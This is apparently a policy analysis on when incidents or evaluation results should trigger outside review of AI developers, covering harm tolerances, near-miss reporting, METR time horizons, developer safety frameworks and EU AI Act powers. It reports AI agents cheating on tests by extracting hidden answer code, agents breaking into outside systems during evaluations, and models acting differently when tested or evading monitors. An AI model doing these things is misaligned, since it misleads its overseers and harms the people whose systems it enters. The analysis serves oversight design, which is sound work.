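Some thresholds are impractical to test. A developer deciding whether an incident infringed EU law on fundamental rights would have to identify every relevant obligation and work out what a breach of each looks like in its own data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are easy to apply but so high that they would miss, for example, a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. The financial rules are more practical, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or a loss of €100,000.

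The remaining weakness is that the laws are written for discrete events, while psychological harm from chatbots has no start date or single occurrence to report. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition, meaning continuing low-level harm across many people. If its presence alone counts as crossing the review threshold, the trigger is always active. Otherwise, the harm never appears in the count.

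### Tolerances for continuing harm

Their solution comes from finance. Banks always lose some money to fraud, so they compare losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI regulator could do the same in three steps:

1. Agree on categories of harm, so that OpenAI and Anthropic measure the same thing.
2. Measure continuously, instead of publishing an occasional study.
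3. Set tolerances, such as a sudden jump above the baseline or a sustained rise over several months.

If the baseline is OpenAI's 0.07% and the regulator sets the tolerance at 0.09%, crossing it would mean that about 140,000 more of the around 700 million weekly users were showing signs of distress each week. Chance would not explain that increase, because if cases are independent, it typically moves a count of 500,000 by only about 700. This indicator therefore avoids the main problem with small incident counts.

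A change in the measuring tool could still cause a false alarm. Developers use automated classifiers to find these conversations, and a more sensitive classifier would flag more distress among the same users. Running the old and new classifiers side by side for a few months would show how much of a rise came from the switch.

Choosing a baseline is harder. If the regulator adopts today's rate, it accepts 500,000 people a week as normal and reacts only when things get worse. It could add a fixed ceiling on the rate, but someone would have to decide how much distress is acceptable, and data can't settle that. The regulator would also need to know how many of these people were unwell before they used a chatbot. Gomez and colleagues do not propose specific tolerances and say reliable baselines will require sustained data collection, probably from several developers.

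### The dispute over near misses

In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Counting only harmful events therefore leaves out a large source of evidence. People disagree about whether developers should have to report near misses.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes the companies' case for using voluntary channels to report near misses and other early warnings. It argues that broad legal duties would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies would share less if a candid conversation could create a duty to report. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which signed an agreement in March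 2025 to share safety information with each other.

The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in the answer. The Forum says its first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements but gives no figures. The argument is still somewhat persuasive because near-miss schemes in other industries are usually voluntary. Wei and Heim find a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. India's draft AI governance guidelines of January 2025 similarly proposed a national incident database intended to reduce harm rather than find fault.

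Mandatory reporting can also be kept separate from penalties, as it is under Denmark's law on air traffic controllers. Voluntary schemes can fail. American railways copied the aviation system, with NASA again handling the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would do better, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting.

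Treating incidents differently according to severity would resolve much of the dispute. Gomez and colleagues want compulsory reporting of a short list of extreme events before they cause harm, while the Forum is mainly worried about being made to report every anomaly. A law could satisfy both by making reports compulsory for the short list and leaving minor near misses to a confidential scheme. The two sides would still have to agree on cases in between, such as an agent entering a stranger's computer system without doing lasting damage, as several developers' agents did in 2026. Outside investigation of such cases should not depend on the company volunteering them, because the next breach could be much more harmful.

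### A trigger for unauthorised access

Breaches of this kind also suit a review trigger because they are easier to define than psychological harm, they leave records, and they can be counted whether or not anyone was hurt. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Indicator** | The number of times in a quarter that a developer's AI agents enter an outside computer system without permission, by date of entry |
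| **Baseline** | Breaches per million hours of agent activity that the developer has searched, averaged across developers in the first year and then fixed for two years |
| **Threshold** | A count that chance alone would reach in only about 5% of quarters at the baseline rate |
| **Clustering rule** | Breaches with the same root cause within 90 days count as one, but a cluster that affects ten or more organisations starts a review by itself |
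| **Reviewer** | A public body independent of the developer, with access to its logs and staff who can interpret them |
| **Duty** | Request records within 5 working days, finish within 60 days and publish the conclusion with reasons |

The baseline counts breaches per million hours searched, rather than per million total hours, so that a developer does not appear more dangerous just because it searches more of its logs. Suppose a developer's agents commit 200 breaches in 10 million hours. Searching 20% of the logs finds about 40 breaches and searching 30% finds about 60, but the rate is about 20 per million hours searched in both cases.

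At a more realistic baseline of 0.4 breaches per million hours, a developer that searches 10 million hours should find 4, and a review begins at 8, as in the earlier Poisson example. If it searches 15 million hours, it should find 6, and the threshold rises to 11.

The developer could weaken this rule by searching very little. With only 1 million hours searched, a review would begin at 2 breaches, and the rule would catch a doubling of the breach rate only 19% of the time. The regulator should set a minimum number of hours to search and choose the logs at random. Otherwise, a developer that usually checks its most suspicious logs first could lower its rate by adding many harmless ones to the search.

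The clustering rule groups breaches that share a root cause, because counting every breach from one faulty update separately would make false alarms more common. But counting them all as one incident could hide a serious failure, so the size of a cluster matters too. The reviewer should have the final say on which breaches share a root cause, because a developer close to the threshold would benefit from grouping them to lower the count.

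Fixing the baseline for two years prevents a slow deterioration from being treated as normal. But the baseline will become outdated as agents change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to be ready to replace a metric as well as its threshold. CSET recommends an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, and such an agency would fit the reviewer's role. Whether an existing body could do the job depends on its legal powers.

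Each time the incident count crosses the threshold, the reviewer should record whether the cause was a more dangerous model, a better search tool or chance. After a few dozen reviews, the reviewer could estimate what share of crossings came from more dangerous models and adjust the threshold.

### Incidents that should start a review singly

Some incidents are too serious to wait for a second one, much as a single case of smallpox is enough for a government to notify WHO. Combining the third criterion of Gomez and colleagues with the gravest categories in the EU and California gives a list of six:

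- theft of a frontier model's weights, or a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control
- meaningful help from a model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- loss of the developer's ability to stop or control a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
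- a death or life-threatening injury that an AI system probably helped to cause

For the first four, the review should begin without waiting for confirmed harm. If missing a real case could lead to thousands of deaths, a report is worth checking even if there is only a small chance that it is correct. Each item still needs a test that staff can apply quickly. For example, a chatbot that repeats what an encyclopedia says about ricin has not provided meaningful help, and a specialist could usually establish that within a day.

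Triggers based on deaths need the most careful wording, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week and many will die of unrelated causes soon after using one. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a report once a causal link is established or reasonably likely, and a review trigger could use the same standard. The developer should not be the only one who can apply it, since families, doctors and coroners may know about a death long before the company does. California's SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office does not have to review their reports.

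## AI evaluation results as an indicator

A reviewer who treats a score of 70% on a set of hacking puzzles as a warning is making several assumptions about what the score means, because the score itself harms nobody. A break-in at a government website, by contrast, does harm whether or not anyone counts it.

### From a test score to a danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company gets from one to the other. In outline:

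1. Describe a severe harm. OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
2. Work out what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm more likely, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without help.
3. Find tasks that stand in for this ability and that software can mark.
4. Choose in advance a score that suggests the model may have the ability, which OpenAI calls an indicative threshold.
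5. Run the tests and have experts judge the results along with any other evidence.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, makes the judgement in the last step. It can conclude that the model has the dangerous ability, conclude that it doesn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to misuse the model. The indicative threshold therefore triggers a review by the developer itself.

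The third step is the weakest because a model that solves hacking puzzles may still fail against a real bank whose security staff are watching. A model may also manage a kind of attack that the puzzles don't cover, even if it fails the puzzles themselves.

### Too little effort

A test can also understate what a model can do because the testers gave it poor tools, unhelpful instructions or too few attempts. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of attempts and the testers allow it only one. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times and can tell which attempt worked will succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10).

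Anthropic (2026), on the page that records changes to its safety policy, admits that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques such as allowing several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. OpenAI tests its models at their strongest settings, using versions that rarely refuse a request, and still treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The error in such results is mostly a bias toward underestimating capability, so more tests of the same kind would not correct it.

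Test results also depend on the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and carries out the model's moves. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, gives an idea of how much difference a harness can make. It does not measure danger, but harnesses also affect the results of tests that do.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with its reasoning effort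 set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

A regulator with a threshold of 80% would have started a review after one of these tests and not the other. For a dangerous ability, the higher score is usually the one to use, because an attacker will look for the best set-up available. The Standard harness is better for comparing models. Mixing scores from the two set-ups leads to mistakes, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges. The site had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. That comparison gave a gain of 92 points, but the like-for-like gain was 55.

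### Faulty, leaked and exhausted tests

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), an update that Epoch released the next month addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the set.

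The corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. That is reassuring for anyone who wants to know which model is best. It is less reassuring for anyone using a threshold, which depends on the score itself. If a share *w* of the problems have the wrong answer on file and a model solves a share *p* of the sound ones, its score is about

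*p* × (1 − *w*)

A model that solves 90% of the sound problems will score only 60% if a third of the answers are wrong. A trigger set at 75% would miss it, and would then go off when someone corrected the answers, although the model had not changed. (Not every error makes a right answer count as wrong, so this formula would exaggerate the effect on FrontierMath.)

Developers also make mistakes when they run tests. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, on 3 September. Nineteen days later, it corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the test. A reviewer should keep each dated version of the card, as with revised economic statistics.

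A model can look more capable than it is if the test questions or answers were in its training data, because it may be remembering them. OpenAI worried about this when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement that OpenAI built from 20 serious flaws that other people had disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Fresh tasks are scarce, though, and small tests are imprecise. A model that solved 10 of 20 tasks could have a true success rate between about 27% and 73%.

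Even a genuine score of 100% is a problem, because the test can no longer distinguish a model that only just solves every task from a much stronger one. Every later model is also likely to cross whatever threshold the regulator has set. The regulator then needs a harder test.

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

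### One model, three time horizons

The way testers score an attempt can affect a model's result as much as the model's own behavior. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures models by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

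METR estimates the expert's time for each task and then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The horizon is not a ceiling. If *β* were 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would still complete about a third of 24-hour tasks, which is a lot if failed attempts cost an attacker little.

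In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or breaks the rules of the task. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
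|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

At 40 hours a week, these estimates equal about a day and a half, nearly two weeks and nearly seven weeks of work. The upper end of the widest interval is about five and a half years.

None of these ways of counting cheating attempts is obviously right. Cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have done it properly. Finding the hidden answer also takes skill, which matters if the reviewer is worried about hacking. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Such tasks were already scarce. According to METR, only 31 of the 228 tasks in its collection after a January expansion took an expert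 eight hours or more. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

### Three ways to read the result

Suppose that a regulator starts a review when a model's time horizon exceeds 24 hours. The figure is only an illustration. Whether Sol's result starts a review depends on how the rule treats uncertainty:

| A review starts if | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| The central estimate is above 24 hours | No with METR's standard method (11.3), but yes with either of the others (71 and over 270) |
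| The upper end of the interval is above 24 hours | Yes with the standard method (40) and with cheating left out (11,400); the third estimate is already far above the limit |
| The scoring methods give central estimates on both sides of 24 hours | Yes (11.3 is below, the other two are above) |

A rule based on the **central estimate** is simple, but it lets whoever chooses the scoring method largely determine the outcome. Treating each interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives a rough estimate of the chance that the true horizon exceeds 24 hours. That chance is about 12% if cheating counts as failure and about 90% if METR leaves it out. Under the illustrative costs used earlier, a 12% chance justifies a review but not a burdensome hold, while a 90% chance would justify even an automatic penalty.

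If the trigger uses the **upper bound**, uncertainty becomes a reason to look more closely, and a developer that wants to avoid a review has a reason to help make the test more precise. This does not flag every model. METR's earlier report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an upper bound of 5 hours 50 minutes, far below 24 hours. But a sufficiently imprecise test will put the upper bound above any threshold, so the regulator also needs a minimum standard for the test to avoid spending its time on reviews triggered only by poor measurement.

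**Disagreement between methods** reveals an error that the intervals leave out, since each interval is calculated for a fixed scoring method. It cannot be the only rule, because if every method gave a model a horizon of 100 hours, there would be no disagreement to trigger a review.

The upper bound and the disagreement rule work well together if the review starts small. For Sol, the regulator could ask for the records of the cheating attempts on long tasks and have specialists judge whether the model could have solved those tasks without cheating. A few days of this work might settle more than rerunning the whole test.

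METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This reasoning is sensible, but it relies partly on figures from the company under examination. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

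METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. A regulator that wants to trigger a review at 24 hours therefore needs longer tasks or a lower threshold.

### Safety margins

A lower threshold would make sense even with a perfect test, because models improve between tests. Suppose time horizons double every four months and a developer tests every six months. A horizon can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. To get a warning before a model's horizon passes 24 hours, the regulator has to set the threshold at about 8.5 hours. Sol would have crossed that threshold under every scoring method, including METR's standard one.

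Google DeepMind builds a margin of this kind into its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm. It also sets alert thresholds on the company's tests. These thresholds are meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

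The size of the margin is hard to justify. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a buffer large enough that a model which passed its tests should still be safe after a sixfold increase in effective computing power. A year later the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. By May 2025, the standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was instead whether a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. This standard better reflects the limits of the science, but outsiders cannot check whether a model meets it.

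### How developers turn results into duties

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and 11 others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are similar until a model reaches a severe level.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe level** | High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Thresholds that include novel chemical or biological weapons and faster AI research | Critical capability levels, for example in cyberattacks and AI research |
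| **What prompts a closer look** | An indicative threshold on automated tests | Regular Risk Reports on its deployed models, with extra updates on individual models | An alert threshold below the critical level |
| **Who judges** | The Safety Advisory Group advises and company leaders decide | Anthropic, though its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review | Internal governance bodies |
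| **What follows** | High requires safeguards before release. Critical also requires them during development, which must halt until OpenAI has specified them | Anthropic publishes its assessment of the risk and its safety goals, and may pause if it sees fit | A review of the case that the model is safe, before release |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose Anthropic's board. Its powers over outside reviews date from April 2026, and it also approves the reviewer.

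OpenAI's Critical level is the closest to a hold pending review, since work stops until certain conditions are met. But OpenAI both writes those conditions and decides whether a model has reached the level. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had acknowledged the gap and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

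### A doubling of AI progress

A definition that looks precise can still require a lot of judgement. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate take one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole advance.

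AI can double researchers' output without doubling the pace of progress. Suppose researchers' own work takes half the time between one advance and the next, and waiting for computers to train and test models takes the other half. If AI makes the researchers twice as fast, the cycle shrinks to 75% of its former length and progress speeds up by only a third. To double the pace of progress this way, the researchers' half would have to take no time. A company could therefore truthfully report that AI had doubled its staff's output when progress was still well short of the threshold.

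Progress could also double for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as much heavier spending on chips. To apply the test, assessors need a measure of overall capability that works for both 2018 and 2026, and an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help. They also have to decide how long a faster pace must last, because one fast quarter would not show a sustained doubling. Waiting for a full year of data would settle that question, but AI would be speeding up its own development in the meantime.

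OpenAI deals with the delay by using two tests for Critical self-improvement, either of which is enough. The early test is met by an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The late test is met if a model causes an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. The early test needs more judgement, but a reviewer who waited for the late one could find that months of very fast progress had already happened.

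Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with an older threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, in effect replacing the trigger with a regular review. This takes more work, but the review can begin without first settling whether an ambiguous result met the threshold.

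### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI faced a doubtful result of its own in August 2026. Its framework treats a model as Critical in cybersecurity if the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also counts as Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from start to finish.

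- **7 August.** OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that several days of tests, along with expert assessments, meant that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began to monitor all agents that used the model, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety groups.
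- **18 August.** Many of these workloads were still paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run of this type was also on hold, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face in July, in which Astra played no part.
- **28 August.** OpenAI restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements.
- **1 September.** It designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and judged the safeguards good enough for release.
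- **3 September.** It began to release the model, with tighter limits on its advanced cybersecurity abilities.

The designation relied on expert-led assessments as well as test scores. In these assessments, Astra used a web page file, opened in a hardened browser, to take control of a computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. These results are much more direct evidence of danger than a benchmark percentage. The designation still required judgement, because the definition calls for "many" well-defended systems and OpenAI described two, and the company chose the more cautious reading.

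"Cannot rule out" works much like the upper-bound rule, since a developer has to act unless the evidence shows that a model is below the threshold. In this case, it gave OpenAI a reason to tighten security 25 days before the company reached a firm conclusion, and by OpenAI's own assessment the warning was right. One case is little evidence of how often such warnings are right. "Cannot rule out" also becomes less useful as models approach the maximum score on tests, because developers may be unable to rule out a Critical ability in any strong new model. The phrase would then apply to all of them, much as the EU's limit on labour costs applied to 24 of 27 countries.

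The episode was a partial hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, whereas the framework calls for a halt if the company has not specified what safeguards a Critical model needs. On 18 August OpenAI was still defining some of its new requirements and promising to revise the framework. It therefore worked out the conditions for resuming work during the pause, then decided for itself that it had met them. Those conditions may have been good, but a hold is easier to trust when the conditions for ending it are written down in advance.

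### Should a severe result bring a hold?

A review alone leaves the model in use while the reviewers work. In Astra's case that would have meant more than three weeks of ordinary internal use for a model that could break into hardened systems. The harm might be irreversible, since nobody can recall an attack tool once it has spread. Holding the model back during the review also makes delay expensive for the developer, as it did for the owner of Davis-Besse, so the developer has a reason to produce evidence quickly.

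However, evaluation results may be too unreliable to base holds on. A hold on Sol would have depended largely on how METR counted cheating. Holds, like penalties, can also discourage good testing, since a company that gave its model one attempt instead of ten could truthfully report a lower score and avoid the hold.

Delay can also harm the public. OpenAI argues that models like Astra should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do, and a model on hold can't do that. If only one developer stops, a less careful competitor may get ahead. OpenAI's framework therefore lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The company must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

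Anthropic's policy leaves the decision to pause to Anthropic. GovAI considers it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary holds, but a weaker one against holds that an outside body could enforce on every developer at once.

The case for a hold is strongest when a result shows the model doing something dangerous, such as taking over a hardened browser. A score on a stand-in task, or a wide interval that includes the threshold, should normally trigger only a review. A hold could stop only public release and any use of the model with tools outside a secure environment, while allowing the tests and repairs needed to lift it. OpenAI did something similar when it moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first.

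To keep developers from avoiding a hold by testing badly, the rule should set a minimum standard of elicitation or assign the testing to someone other than the developer. It should also set a date by which the reviewer must lift or extend the hold and explain why.

### When the model is already in use

OpenAI had to pause internal activities in August because Astra was already in use inside the company when the worrying results came in. A test before public release comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes while it is still internal. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website in June was also in internal training and testing.

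Developers could run dangerous-capability tests at fixed points during training and allow wider internal use only after seeing the results. OpenAI's framework allows the company to test a version partway through development if it expects severe risks before release. The framework also covers major agents used only within the company. For Astra, OpenAI also introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Astra-based models had to pass these tests before staff could use them, and then went through a period of restricted use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the same progression from contained research to monitored internal use to public release.

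Testing first still leaves some risk, because the test itself can be dangerous. To find out whether a model can attack computers, testers have to give it tools and a target. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cyber evaluation. Testers therefore have to set up containment before the first test.

Monitoring can cover the time between tests. OpenAI's new system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. In this review trigger, a missed deadline starts the pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

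An outside reviewer would have trouble telling how well this indicator works. METR points out that a traditional test before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade a company's monitors, because doing so takes deep access to the company's internal systems. The reviewer could at least require each evaluation result to carry two dates, one for the test and one for the model's first internal use with tools. The gap would show how long the company had used the model this way before testing what it could do.

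## Who can start a review of an AI developer today

An outside body can examine an AI developer's models and records only if the developer agrees or a law gives it the right. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had that right over companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers of the Commission's AI Office, which can demand information, test a model, order changes and impose fines. American states mainly ask for reports, and the federal government relies on agreements with the companies.

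### Five steps in the EU AI Act

| Step | What it allows | What it needs | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | A panel of independent scientists warns the AI Office about a model | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the Act's systemic-risk class | No alert announced |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission asks for documents and answers | A stated legal basis and purpose | Yes, since August |
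| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office tests the model or appoints experts to do so | Too little information from requests, or a systemic risk to investigate | None announced |
| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission tells the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Necessity and, for reducing a systemic risk, an evaluation that raised serious concern | None announced |
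| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach | None announced |

Each of these articles permits the panel or the Commission to act, but none requires either of them to do so in response to an incident or test score.

The evidence required generally rises with the burden on the company, as the decision rules for reviews and penalties would suggest. A suspicion is enough for an alert, while a fine requires a breach of the law. Article 93 is an exception because it requires an evaluation before the Commission can make a company reduce a systemic risk, but not before the Commission can make it withdraw the model, which is usually a heavier burden.

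Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe. It can fine a company for an incident itself only if the company broke one of its duties, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

Of the bodies in the Act, the scientific panel comes closest to being able to trigger a review independently. Under the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel may send an alert, and the Commission may then use its powers after informing the board of member states. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2025) adds that at least a simple majority of the panel should agree to an alert. The Commission may therefore lawfully take no action even when a majority of the panel has given a reasoned warning of a concrete danger.

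So far the panel has had influence in ways other than alerts. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after a special meeting on 9 October, and it mentions no alert.

Other people can bring a problem to the AI Office too. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain if they think its developer has broken the rules, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the AI Office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers. The AI Office doesn't have to open a review after a complaint or a tip, but it can learn things from either that a developer has left out.

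### The first information requests

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first requests on 29 August, in two sets. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported in October that the EU had sent over 30 requests, so most of them must have been about copyright and transparency.

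It is unclear whether the first requests were binding. Mondaq says they were. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request under another part of the Act, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. The title may matter less here, since Article 101 allows fines for model developers that ignore a request. Nobody has had to test this, because all the companies replied, according to a November statement by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology.

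On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

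Virkkunen's reason for asking suggests that incident counts would be hard to rely on. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the companies had sent reports, but the Commission did not have a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

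In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both companies, which is true in the everyday sense. But in November Virkkunen still spoke of opening investigations as a possible next step, and an open letter that Uuk summarises urged the Commission to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines, which suggests it had not yet begun them.

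A lack of staff may be one reason for caution. The AI Office employs around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express, and their work covers much more than frontier models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

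Reviewers also need access to the models. In May 2026, before its new powers began, the Commission depended on companies to offer it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had volunteered access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos. The Commission later tested Mythos, but American export controls delayed the test by months, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Article 92 lets the AI Office demand access from the developer, but that is of limited use when another government is blocking it.

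### Whether the Act covers testing

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incident. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, made a similar complaint about gaps in the law.

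The Commission disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. In his view, this happened with Hugging Face.

The official's reading makes practical sense, because a company shouldn't escape the law by calling a break-in a test. But the exemption doesn't exclude tests that go wrong, so a court might agree with the lawyers. A developer would have more trouble using the exemption for a model that was already on sale. For models still in development, the Commission's power to review the kind of incident seen in 2026 depends on an interpretation that no court has confirmed.

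If the Act applies only after a model has escaped and done something in Europe, the Commission has no clear power to investigate a near miss inside the company.

### When signatories have to look again

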